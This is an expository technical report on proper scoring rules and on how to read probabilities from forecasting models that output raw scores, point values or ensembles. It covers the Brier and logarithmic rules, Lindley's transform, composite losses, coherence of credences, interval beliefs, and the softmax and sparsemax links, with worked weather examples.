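# Scoring rules and elicitation for forecasts from models that do not output probabilities

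## What it means to elicit a belief from a model that reports no probability

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast using the stated probability and whether the event happened. Here the score is a loss, so smaller is better. The rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a smaller loss by stating a probability other than the one she believes. Economists and statisticians use proper scoring rules to elicit beliefs, which means getting forecasters to reveal probabilities that nobody else can see. People who build forecasting software use them to fit and compare their models.

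The study of scoring rules began with weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to check forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. He proposed a quadratic rule. According to the history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), I. J. Good added a logarithmic rule in 1952, and John McCarthy first stated the idea of propriety clearly in 1956. In all of this early work the forecaster reports a probability, but many forecasting models report something else.

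### Outputs that are not probabilities

A program that sorts tomorrow's weather into rain, cloud or sun may give each a raw score, a real number on no fixed scale that is larger for likelier outcomes. Another program may give a single point value, such as a maximum temperature of 21 °C for a city. A river model may give an unnormalised density, which assigns each possible water level a non-negative weight, so that three metres comes out twice as likely as four. Until someone works out the total of the weights over all levels, they don't give the probability of any range of levels. A weather centre may run its simulation fifty times from slightly different starting conditions and publish the results as samples. A trader may bet, by buying twenty contracts that each pay a dollar if it rains.

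The usual labels hide some of these differences. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, counts an ensemble forecast (the fifty runs) as probabilistic, alongside a stated chance of rain. But 35 wet runs out of 50 give a 70% chance of rain only if someone treats the runs as equally likely. The point value is also ambiguous, because 21 °C could be the mean of what the forecaster expects, the median or the most likely value, which can differ. A purchase at 60 cents shows at most that the buyer put the chance of rain above 60%, and only if she was trying to make money.

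The rest of this report uses the example of a model that gives three exclusive outcomes, rain, cloud and sun, the raw scores (2, 1, 0). Rain ranks first, but its probability depends on how the scores are converted. Dividing each score by the sum gives (0.67, 0.33, 0). Exponentiating first and then dividing, a common choice in machine learning, gives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Both methods give rain a probability of about 0.67, but the first makes sun impossible and the second gives it a 9% chance. The scores alone don't determine which conversion is right, because that depends on the link, the function that connects raw scores with probabilities, and on the loss used to fit the model.

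### Reports, beliefs and losses

Whatever the model or forecaster hands over is its report. A belief is a probability distribution over the outcomes, and for a yes-or-no event a single number p fixes it. Suppose for now that the report is also a probability, q, and write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. A scoring rule assigns a loss ℓ(q, y) to each pair. A forecaster with belief p who reports q has the expected loss

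p·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, the report q = p minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if q = p is always the only report that minimizes it.

The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. With more than two outcomes, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the reported probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier rule gives a penalty of (q − y)². Its version for several outcomes adds up the squared errors over all of them, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. On a yes-or-no event, that sum is 2(q − y)² because it counts the same error twice. Both versions are in use, so published Brier scores can be compared only after checking which version each paper uses.

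Neither rule works directly on raw scores. If the logarithmic rule is applied to (2, 1, 0), the loss is −ln 2, or −0.69, when it rains and infinite when it is sunny. Multiplying all three scores by ten lowers the loss on a rainy day by 2.30, although the forecast is no better.

A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper even when the report is a probability. Perhaps the most natural rule scores a forecast by |q − y|, the distance between the reported probability q and the outcome y, which machine-learning practitioners average over many cases and call the mean absolute error. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7, her expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she minimizes her expected loss by reporting q = 1 rather than 0.7.

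| Report q (belief 0.7) | Expected linear loss | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the linear rule, her expected loss is 0.42 if she reports her true belief of 0.7, but only 0.30 if she exaggerates to 1. The expected Brier and logarithmic losses, in the other two columns, are lowest when she reports 0.7. The same holds for any belief p. The derivative of the expected Brier loss with respect to the report q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, and the expected logarithmic loss also has its only minimum there.

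Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, work out the best report under the linear rule for every belief p: 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. They also describe a general way to make improper rules proper, which is to score each report as if the forecaster had instead submitted the report that minimizes expected loss under her stated belief. Applied to the linear rule, this method produces the zero-one loss, which is 0 if the outcome the report favoured occurs and 1 otherwise. The new rule is proper, since a forecaster can no longer gain by exaggerating, but it is not strictly proper. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 receive identical losses, so a forecaster who believes one has no reason to avoid the other, and we can safely infer from her report only which outcome she thought more likely.

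### Where the convex function comes from

All proper rules for a yes-or-no event come from a single construction, which uses convex sets, convex functions and tangents. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The probabilities from 0 to 1 form a convex set, and so do the distributions over three outcomes, because a mixture of two distributions is again a distribution. A function on a convex set is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph, and strictly convex if the chord lies above the graph everywhere between its ends. A tangent is a straight line that touches the graph of a convex function at some point and never rises above it. At a corner, several lines do this, and any of them can be used. Mathematicians call their slopes subgradients.

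Now hold the report q fixed and let the belief p vary. The expected loss is then a straight line in p, which runs from ℓ(q, 0) at p = 0 to ℓ(q, 1) at p = 1. Every possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule the lowest line at belief p is the line for the report p, because honesty is optimal. Put a minus sign in front of everything, and the line for the report p becomes the highest one at p. Call its height there G(p). So G is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, and an upper edge of that kind is always convex. The line for the report q meets this edge at p = q and stays at or below it elsewhere, which makes it a tangent, and its equation is

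−[p·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(q, 0)] = G(q) + (p − q)·G′(q),

where G′(q) is the slope. Setting p = 1 and then p = 0 gives the two losses:

ℓ(q, 1) = −G(q) − (1 − q)·G′(q)

ℓ(q, 0) = −G(q) + q·G′(q)

The converse also holds. If these two formulas define the losses from any convex G, each report's line is a tangent to G. Tangents never rise above G, so no report beats the honest one. If G is strictly convex, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

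McCarthy (1956) and the statistician Leonard Savage (1971) arrived at this representation. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's version using convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved it for forecasts of practically any kind of quantity. Their theorem requires that a loss be infinite only when the report and the outcome conflict, as when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens. Restricting beliefs to a family, such as the normal distributions, does not make extra rules available. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, proved that any rule that is proper on the family extends to a proper rule on all mixtures of its members.

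The Brier rule provides a quick check, with G(p) = −p(1 − p) and slope 2p − 1. If the event happens, the loss is q(1 − q) − (1 − q)(2q − 1) = (1 − q)². If it does not happen, the loss is q(1 − q) + q(2q − 1) = q². The logarithmic rule follows in the same way from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For a scoring rule to be proper, minus an honest forecaster's expected loss must be a convex function of her probability p, and the line for each report, which gives minus the expected loss from that report at each p, must never rise above that curve. The linear rule meets only the first condition. An honest forecaster expects to lose 2p(1 − p) under it, twice her expected Brier loss, and −2p(1 − p) is convex. But the line for the report 0.7 has slope 0.4, while the tangent to the curve at 0.7 has slope 0.8. The line therefore crosses the curve, and wherever it is above the curve, a forecaster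 does better by reporting 0.7 than by being honest.

The price of a misreport can be read off the same picture. A forecaster with belief p who reports q expects to lose more than an honest one by the amount

G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)·G′(q).

The extra expected loss from reporting q when the belief is p is the gap, at p, between the convex function and its tangent at q, called the Bregman divergence. For the Brier rule it is (p − q)². This matches the table, where reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both miss the belief of 0.7 by 0.2 and both add 0.04 to the expected loss. For the logarithmic rule it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Under that rule the report of 0.9 adds 0.154 and the report of 0.5 adds only 0.082, so overconfidence is penalized more. The divergence also generally changes when belief and report are swapped. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster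 who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 loses an extra 0.116, compared with 0.154 for one who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9.

The same picture holds for three or more outcomes, with flat surfaces in place of lines and a vector of slopes in place of G′. Suppose that (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) is the right reading of the weather model's raw scores (2, 1, 0), and someone reports (0.67, 0.33, 0) instead. The extra expected loss is about 0.016 under the several-outcome Brier rule. Under the logarithmic rule it is infinite, because the reported probability of sun is 0 when sun has a 9% chance.

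*Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) relates G to decisions. Suppose a traveller can ride, which is worth 4 to her in any weather, or walk, which is worth 10 if the sky is clear and 2 if it snows. She should walk as long as the probability of snow is below 3/4. Scoring a forecast by how well she does when she follows it gives a proper rule, whose G consists of two straight lines that meet at 3/4. Two forecasts receive different losses only if they fall on opposite sides of 3/4. A traveller with other values would have a different threshold. Smooth rules amount to averages over many such travellers. In a representation that Gneiting and Raftery take from the statistician Mark Schervish, the Brier rule weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, while the logarithmic rule gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

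### Paying a forecaster and fitting a model

"Elicit" can mean paying a forecaster by a rule, such as a dollar minus her Brier loss, or using a loss to fit a model to past cases or compare models on new ones. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, treat the payment rule and the machine-learning loss as the same object. They are mathematically the same, but they work under different conditions.

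Paying a forecaster for her report assumes that she has a belief, wants the largest expected reward, and has no other stake in what she reports. Any of these assumptions can fail. If she dislikes risk, she will shade a belief of 0.7 towards one half, because that brings her two possible payments closer together. A payer who knows her attitude to risk can correct for this by applying the proper rule to her utility instead of her money. Contests are worse. When only the best forecaster wins a prize, as in competitions on the machine-learning platform Kaggle, forecasters aim to come first, and Frongillo and Waggoner point out that this distorts the incentive to be accurate. Rescaling scores can also cause problems. Meteorologists often express a forecaster's average loss relative to that of a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting ratio is generally improper even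 if the underlying rule is proper.

A paid forecaster may also have to do some work to form her belief. Suppose she starts at 0.5, and an hour's study would move her to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Studying would reduce her expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.16, so she will study only if the extra payment for that 0.09 reduction is worth an hour of her time. The reduction equals the average value of G after studying minus its value before, so a rule whose G is linear over the relevant range gives her no reason to study.

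Money can't motivate a program that outputs (2, 1, 0), and the program may have no private opinion to reveal. Instead, a person or an algorithm adjusts its parameters to minimize the average loss over past cases. In the mathematics, the distribution of the data replaces the belief. This distribution is how often rain, cloud and sun actually follow the conditions given to the program. A strictly proper rule has its smallest expected loss where the report equals that distribution, so a successful fit recovers a frequency, and calling it the model's belief is a convenience. The assumptions change too. Future cases have to resemble the past ones, there have to be enough past cases, the search has to find the minimum, and the right answer has to be among the functions the model can express. Frongillo and Waggoner attach this last condition to their account of regression, and it is easy to overlook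 because strict propriety sounds like a guarantee.

The guarantee can fail when a model cannot report the true probabilities. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in the dry season and 50% in the wet season, and the seasons are equally long. A model with one adjustable number, t, reports t in the dry season and 2t in the wet season. Fitting it with the Brier rule on unlimited data gives t = 0.22, so it reports 22% and 44%. The logarithmic rule gives 21% and 42%. Both rules are strictly proper, but all four reports are wrong. No value of t gives 10% and 50%, so fitting selects the reports with the smallest average Bregman divergence among those the model can make. Which reports those are depends on the builder's choice of G.

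Too little data has a similar effect on a model that could represent the true probability. If the only data are ten dry days in a row, the best-scoring report under either rule is a zero probability of rain. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty on the first wet day is then infinite.

Comparing finished models is less demanding because it involves no search, though Gneiting and Raftery caution that average losses are directly comparable only when the models have forecast the same cases. The choice of rule can still decide the result. Suppose a river floods in 1% of years, and one model always reports 0.1% while another always reports 3%. The first model has the lower excess loss under the Brier rule (0.00008 against 0.0004), but the second has the lower excess loss under the logarithmic rule (0.009 against 0.014). Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can disagree about imperfect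 forecasters even with infinite data, and the only remedy is to choose a rule that suits the application. An insurer that set its premiums by the first model would collect a tenth of what the floods cost it, so it would do better to use the logarithmic ranking.

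## Reading one real number as a probability

Many yes-or-no models give one real number for an event, such as a raw score of 2 for rain. In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley showed how to turn such a number into a probability using only the loss the forecaster was trying to minimize. Nau (1981), who extends an earlier version of the argument in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, explains that Lindley wanted to know whether a loss could justify confidence levels, fuzzy logic or any other way of describing uncertainty if its values could not be converted into probabilities. Lindley concluded that no loss could. The same formula works for a fitted model, with the frequency in the data replacing the forecaster's belief.

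### The probability implied by a loss

Let f(x, 1) be the loss for giving the number x when the event happens, and f(x, 0) the loss when it does not. A forecaster with belief p expects to lose p·f(x, 1) + (1 − p)·f(x, 0). Write f′ for the slope of the loss as x changes. At the best x the slope of the expected loss is zero, unless x is at the end of its range:

p·f′(x, 1) + (1 − p)·f′(x, 0) = 0.

Solving for p gives Lindley's transform:

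P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1)).

Nau reads this as a bet. Raising x slightly reduces the forecaster's loss if the event happens and increases it if the event does not. If she is content to stay at x, she must regard that small bet as fair, and P(x) is the price at which it is fair.

Squared loss is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. The slopes are −2(1 − x) and 2x, so P(x) = x. Logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−x)) if the event happens and ln(1 + e^x) if it does not, which gives P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic function. Exponential loss is e^(−x) or e^x in the same two cases, which gives P(x) = e^x/(e^x + e^(−x)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), the logistic function of 2x.

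| Raw score x | Squared loss | Logistic loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | none | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A raw score of 2 for rain means a probability of 88% if the model was fitted with logistic loss and 98% if it was fitted with exponential loss. Applying the plain logistic function to a model fitted with exponential loss therefore understates its confidence. Under squared loss, no probability of rain corresponds to a score of 2, because a score of 1 has a lower loss whether or not it rains.

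### What Lindley assumed

Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, lists the four assumptions of the 1982 paper. First, the total loss for several events is the sum of the separate losses. Second, a rational set of numbers is not dominated, which here means that no other set does at least as well in every case and better in some. Third, only one number is acceptable for an impossible event, and only one, larger number is acceptable for a certain event. Fourth, the numbers range over a closed, bounded interval with those two values inside it, and each of the two losses has a continuous slope that is zero at at most one point.

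Under these assumptions, if nothing dominates a forecaster's numbers, their transforms obey the laws of probability. They lie between 0 and 1, the transforms for an event and its opposite add up to one, and the multiplication law holds for conditional probabilities. (For a conditional forecast, the loss counts only if the condition is met.)

The adding-up law shows how the proof works. Suppose a forecaster gives x to rain and y to no rain, then changes them by small amounts a and b. Her total loss changes by

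a·f′(x, 1) + b·f′(y, 0) if it rains, and

a·f′(x, 0) + b·f′(y, 1) if it does not.

With two amounts to choose, she can make both changes negative unless f′(x, 1)·f′(y, 1) = f′(x, 0)·f′(y, 0), which rearranges to P(x) + P(y) = 1. Under exponential loss, for example, scores of 0.5 for rain and −0.2 for no rain have transforms of 0.73 and 0.40, which add up to 1.13. If she moves the scores to 0.35 and −0.35, her total loss falls from 1.425 to 1.409 if it rains and from 2.870 to 2.838 if it does not.

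Exponential and logistic losses do not strictly satisfy Lindley's fourth assumption, because no finite score expresses certainty. Nau's version of the result covers them by allowing intervals of any length. It requires that the loss be bounded below, that f(x, 0) rise and f(x, 1) fall as x grows, and that P(x) run from 0 at one end of the scale to 1 at the other.

Even then, the formula finds only the reports where the expected loss is flat, and the loss may be at a maximum there instead of a minimum. Nau's counterexample uses the loss x − sin(3πx)/(3π) when the event fails, and the same loss with 1 − x in place of x when it happens. As x goes from 0 to 1, the transform rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again. A report of 1/2 transforms to a probability of 1/2, but it is the worst report for a forecaster who believes 1/2, with an expected loss of 0.61. Her best reports are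 1/6 and 5/6, with an expected loss of 0.39. If she reports 1/2 for both rain and no rain, her transforms add up to one, yet she would have a lower total loss by reporting 1/6 for both, whether or not it rains.

The formula is safe to use if P(x) is strictly increasing. Each x is then the single best report for exactly one belief. Under the same condition, Nau proves the converse of Lindley's theorem, which says that numbers whose transforms obey the probability laws are never dominated. P(x) is strictly increasing whenever both losses are strictly convex in x, but it can also be strictly increasing when they are not.

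If the loss has a corner, the transform can jump, and Nau shows that a report at the corner then gives only a lower and an upper probability. For example, add 0.2·|x − 0.5| to the squared loss and let x range from 0.1 to 0.9. A forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.6, and we can still recover her belief because P(0.6) = 0.7. But everyone with a belief between 0.4 and 0.6 reports 0.5, so we can infer only that range from the report.

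### Composite losses

Nau notes that any loss with a strictly increasing transform P becomes a proper scoring rule once each number x is relabelled P(x). After relabelling, exponential loss gives a reported probability q a loss of √((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and √(q/(1 − q)) if it does not. An honest forecaster with belief p has an expected loss of 2√(p(1 − p)), so the rule's convex function G is −2√(p(1 − p)).

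Machine-learning practitioners usually work in the opposite direction, starting with a proper rule ℓ(q, y) and choosing a link ψ, an increasing function that gives each probability q a raw score x = ψ(q). They score x by converting it back to q and applying the rule, which gives a composite loss. If the rule is strictly proper, the best raw score for a belief p is ψ(p) for any increasing link, and converting it back gives p. Logistic loss, for instance, combines the logarithmic rule with the link ln(q/(1 − q)).

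The link affects how easy the model is to fit. Fitting algorithms usually adjust the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and if the loss is convex, they can't get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. A proper loss may not be convex in the raw score. Convex losses can also be improper, as with the linear rule |q − y|, which is convex in q. Hinge loss, a popular convex loss for classifiers, recovers only which outcome is more likely.

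The condition for convexity follows from the formulas for proper losses in terms of G. Let w(q) be the second derivative of G, which is constant for the Brier rule and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic rule. As q changes, the loss has slope −(1 − q)·w(q) if the event happens and q·w(q) if it does not. Dividing by ψ′(q) gives the slopes in x. Both losses are convex in x if these slopes never fall as x rises, which works out (for smooth w and ψ) as

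−1/q ≤ w′(q)/w(q) − ψ″(q)/ψ′(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q)

for every q between 0 and 1. The right-hand inequality makes the loss convex when the event happens, and the left-hand one does the same when it does not.

The canonical link, ψ(q) = G′(q), always satisfies both. It gives ψ′ = w, so the middle expression is zero and the loss is convex. The loss is G*(x) if the event does not happen and G*(x) − x if it does, where G*(x), the convex conjugate of G, is the largest value of xq − G(q) over all q. For the logarithmic rule, the canonical link is ln(q/(1 − q)) and G*(x) = ln(1 + e^x), which gives logistic loss again. For the Brier rule, the link is 2q − 1, which restricts raw scores to between −1 and 1 and is therefore awkward for a model whose scores can be any size.

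A link that is not canonical for its rule can also work. For example, the link for exponential loss is half of ln(q/(1 − q)), and the middle expression lies exactly halfway between the two bounds.

The common combination of the Brier rule with a logistic output fails. Here w is constant and the middle expression is 1/q − 1/(1 − q), so both inequalities hold only for q between 1/3 and 2/3, or raw scores between about −0.69 and 0.69. The problem is worst for confident mistakes, which an algorithm that follows the slope of the loss will be slow to correct. If a model gives rain a raw score of −6, a probability of 0.25%, and it rains, the Brier loss is nearly 1 but its slope is only −0.005. Logistic loss is about 200 times as steep at the same point.

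A downhill search on the Brier loss can also end up in the wrong place. Suppose the raw score is t times some measurement, and that it rained in a past case where the measurement was 1 and stayed dry in another where it was 10. The total Brier loss is smallest, at about 0.32, when t is near −0.2. But a downhill search from t = 1 will increase t forever, with the loss approaching 1. Logistic loss has a single minimum for the same data, near t = −0.28, and a careful downhill search reaches it from any start. This guarantee holds because the raw score is a linear function of t. It generally fails for a neural network, whichever loss its builder picks, although tiny slopes are still a reason to avoid the Brier rule with a logistic output.

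### Credences that do not add up

Lindley's theorem allows any scale, but a forecaster's numbers often already look like probabilities. The question is then whether they obey the laws of probability. Philosophers call such numbers credences, meaning degrees of belief that may or may not obey those laws. For example, a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A violates them, because the two must sum to 1.

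The older argument against such credences treats them as prices. If she regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A happens, and 50 cents as fair for a ticket on not-A, a bettor can sell her both. She pays $1.10 and gets back a dollar, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her prices added up to less than a dollar, the bettor would buy both tickets from her instead. Bruno de Finetti proved the general result in 1937. Nau's version covers any finite collection of events and includes conditional bets. It states that either the prices agree with some probability distribution or some combination of bets guarantees a loss for the person who set them. Linear programming can find the distribution or, if there isn't one, the dual problem gives the bets.

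The argument depends on a bettor who will take the certain profit. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Three Paths to Subjective Probability*, doubts that a rational bettor always would. If the bettor is 99.9% sure that A will not happen, selling only the ticket on A earns her an expected 59.9 cents, and also selling the ticket on not-A would cut her expected profit to 10 cents. She therefore prefers to sell only the ticket on A, and the forecaster with incoherent prices is no longer certain to lose.

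Scoring rules do not require an opponent. Under the Brier rule, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A have a total loss of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if A happens and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it does not. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have total losses of 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower by 0.005 in either case, so the forecaster can see that she should switch without knowing anything about A.

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved two results for every continuous, strictly proper rule when the total loss is the sum of the losses on a finite list of events. If a forecast is incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution matches it, some coherent forecast has a lower loss whatever happens. No other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. Both results still hold if each event has its own proper rule.

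Their proof is geometric. Each way the events could turn out is a list of zeros and ones, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the mixtures of the possible lists. They form a convex set. Apart from a constant for each outcome, the total loss is the Bregman divergence between the list that comes true and the forecast. Now move an incoherent forecast f to the coherent forecast g for which the divergence between g and f is smallest. For every possible list v,

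d(v, g) ≤ d(v, f) − d(g, f),

much as in Pythagoras's theorem, so the loss falls by at least d(g, f) in every case. In the example the fall is exactly 0.005, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45).

The theorem also applies to incoherence that is harder to spot. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F that must happen whenever E does. Under the Brier rule, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both. This forecast lowers the loss from 0.205 to 0.125 if both happen, from 1.105 to 0.625 if only F does, and from 1.205 to 1.125 if neither does.

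How incoherent credences should be made coherent depends on the scoring rule. For credences of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in not-A, the Brier rule leads to (0.7, 0.3) and the logarithmic rule to (0.75, 0.25). Under the Brier rule, replacing the original credences with (0.75, 0.25) would increase the loss if A is false. The usual quick fix, dividing each credence by their sum, gives (0.64, 0.36). So a program's incoherent credences do not by themselves determine which coherent ones should replace them.

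Later work examined which conditions the theorem needs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave conditions under which a strictly proper rule can replace the quadratic one in de Finetti's theory while betting and scoring still lead to the same idea of coherence. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, recounts how the philosopher Richard Pettigrew announced that the theorem does not require the total loss to be a sum. Pettigrew's proof was flawed, but Michael Nielsen and Pruss found correct proofs. These proofs still assumed continuity, which Pruss replaced with a weaker condition that he proved to be the weakest possible.

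His counterexample shows what can go wrong without it. There are two outcomes, and the losses jump at a probability of one half. Written as losses with a constant added, the scores for an even forecast are 0.29 if the first outcome occurs and 1.29 if the second does, for an expected loss of 0.79. Every probability forecast has a loss of at least 1.29 under one of the two outcomes. Suppose an incoherent forecast has a loss of 0.80 under either outcome. Every forecaster with coherent beliefs still expects a smaller loss from an honest forecast, so the rule stays proper. But no coherent forecast has a smaller loss than the incoherent one under both outcomes, because the jump leaves a gap in the available pairs of losses and the incoherent forecast's pair lies in that gap.

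### Does the choice of rule presuppose probability?

Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, thinks that arguments of this kind are circular. He says that the general idea of accuracy establishes very little and that the conclusion comes from a careful choice of scoring rule. The proof fails if the exponent in the Brier rule is changed from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99.

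The size of the failure is easy to work out. Suppose three exclusive outcomes are equally likely. With an exponent of 2.01, the best credence in each is 0.3349, and the three add up to 1.005. With 1.99 they add up to 0.995. An exponent of 3 makes the best credences 0.414 each, with a sum of 1.24, and the credences (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) are themselves dominated. They cost 0.370 whatever happens, against 0.343 for the larger ones. (With only two outcomes the credences still add up to one, by symmetry.)

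Norton also argues that the Brier rule does not encourage honest reports of non-probabilistic credences. If a forecaster uses her credences of 0.6 and 0.5 as weights on the two possible losses, she minimizes the weighted total by reporting 0.545 and 0.455. In his view, the rule rewards her for pretending that her credences are probabilities.

One reply returns to Lindley, who never required the scoring rule to be proper. His transform for exponent 3 turns 0.414 into 1/3. Ajalloeian, in the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, accepts that requiring strict propriety begs the question and uses an improved version of Lindley's argument to avoid that requirement. This version reaches the weaker conclusion that a rational forecaster's numbers need only become probabilities under the transform that the forecaster's own scoring rule determines.

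How much this matters depends on what the numbers are for. Molinari reports two readings from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. If only the ordering of beliefs matters, 0.414 and 1/3 are two ways to write the same thing. If the numbers themselves matter, Lindley's theorem shows how much more one must assume to get ordinary probability. Under exponent 3, for example, credences combine by a definite rule other than addition. Two exclusive outcomes with credences of 0.414 each combine to 0.586, the number for a probability of 2/3. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers used this kind of freedom to argue against Lindley in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*. They showed that decomposable measures, in which the numbers for two exclusive events determine the number for their union, can be admissible when losses are added together. Fuzzy logics use such measures.

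Lindley's argument still assumes additive, smooth losses, so someone who rejects those assumptions can reject the conclusion. Norton's objection therefore counts against the claim that all rational belief must be probabilistic, but much less against using scoring rules on forecasting models. Norton himself calls it benign to tailor the rules to probabilities where people already take the forecasts to be probabilities, and the frequencies to which a builder fits a model add up to one whatever loss the builder uses.

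### Beliefs that are sets of probabilities

A different objection is that one number may be too precise. Someone who knows little about a new drug may be willing to say only that its chance of working is between 0.4 and 0.7. She would buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the drug works for 40 cents, sell one for 70 cents, and do neither at prices in between. Nau extends de Finetti's theorem to such pairs of prices, showing that nobody can make her lose for certain as long as some probability distribution fits between all her buying and selling prices. One pair of prices can also narrow another. If she gives 0.2 to 0.5 for the drug not working, its chance of working must be at least 0.5, so her original interval shrinks to 0.5 to 0.7.

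Getting her to reveal the interval is harder. If she must trade at the prices she quotes, she can protect herself by offering to buy at zero and sell at a dollar, which reveals nothing about her interval. Scoring the interval does not work either. Suppose a payer applies the Brier rule to both ends of the interval and averages the two losses. Reporting 0.4 to 0.7 then gives a loss of 0.225 if the drug works and 0.325 if it does not. Reporting only the midpoint, 0.55, gives smaller losses of 0.2025 and 0.3025, respectively.

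Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule with real-number losses is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. To see why for a single event, suppose a rule is continuous and strictly proper for single probabilities, and an interval report has loss a if the event happens and b if it does not. Either reporting 0 gives a smaller loss than the interval in both cases, or some single probability q also has loss a when the event happens. In the second case, if q has a loss below b when the event does not happen, the interval is never better than q and sometimes worse. If that loss is b or more, a forecaster who believes q does at least as well by reporting the interval, which contradicts strict propriety. A forecaster with an interval belief can therefore always do at least as well by reporting a single number.

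A reader cannot recover the interval from that single number, and what the reader can infer depends on how she chooses when the probabilities in her set would lead to different reports. If she guards against the worst case under the Brier rule, she reports 0.5 for the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, because the penalty for 0.5 is 0.25 whether or not the event occurs. She would also report 0.5 for an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, or if she were certain that the chance was exactly one half.

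## Reading a vector of raw scores as a distribution

When a model scores three or more exclusive outcomes, its raw scores form a vector x, such as (2, 1, 0) for rain, cloud and sun. To use them as a forecast, we need a distribution q, whose entries are at least zero and add up to one. The convex conjugate, which gave the logistic loss for a single score in the previous section, also gives us a way to turn a vector of scores into a distribution and a convex loss for fitting the scores.

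### From scores to a distribution

Suppose we could choose any distribution q and earn the average raw score under it, x·q = x₁q₁ + x₂q₂ + x₃q₃. With scores of (2, 1, 0) we would put all the probability on rain and earn 2. Now add a fee G(q), a convex function that is low when q is spread out and high when q is concentrated. The best distribution trades a high average score against a low fee. The convex conjugate of G is the most we can earn after the fee:

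G*(x) = the largest value of x·q − G(q) over all distributions q.

The gradient of G*, the vector of its slopes, is the best distribution q. If the score for rain rises by a small amount ε and q stays the same, the total rises by ε·q₁. Adjusting q as well adds almost nothing, because small changes around the best choice barely affect the total. So the slope of G* with respect to the score for rain is q₁, and likewise for the other outcomes. If G is strictly convex, there is only one best distribution.

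Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, work out this distribution for many choices of G. The best known is negative entropy, G(q) = q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + q₃ ln q₃. At the best q, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the total unchanged, so xᵢ − ln qᵢ has to be the same for every outcome. Each probability is then proportional to the exponential of its score:

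qᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃)).

This link is softmax, the exponentiate-and-divide conversion from the first section. For (2, 1, 0), the exponentials add up to 11.11, and the distribution is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). G*(x) is the logarithm of the sum, 2.41. Putting all the probability on rain would give only 2, and spreading it evenly would give 2.10.

Another choice of G is half the squared length of q, ½(q₁² + q₂² + q₃²). The best q is then the distribution closest to x in Euclidean distance. Martins and Astudillo introduced this link in 2016 and called it sparsemax. It subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the number chosen so that the final values add up to one. For (2, 1, 0) that number is 1, and the distribution is (1, 0, 0).

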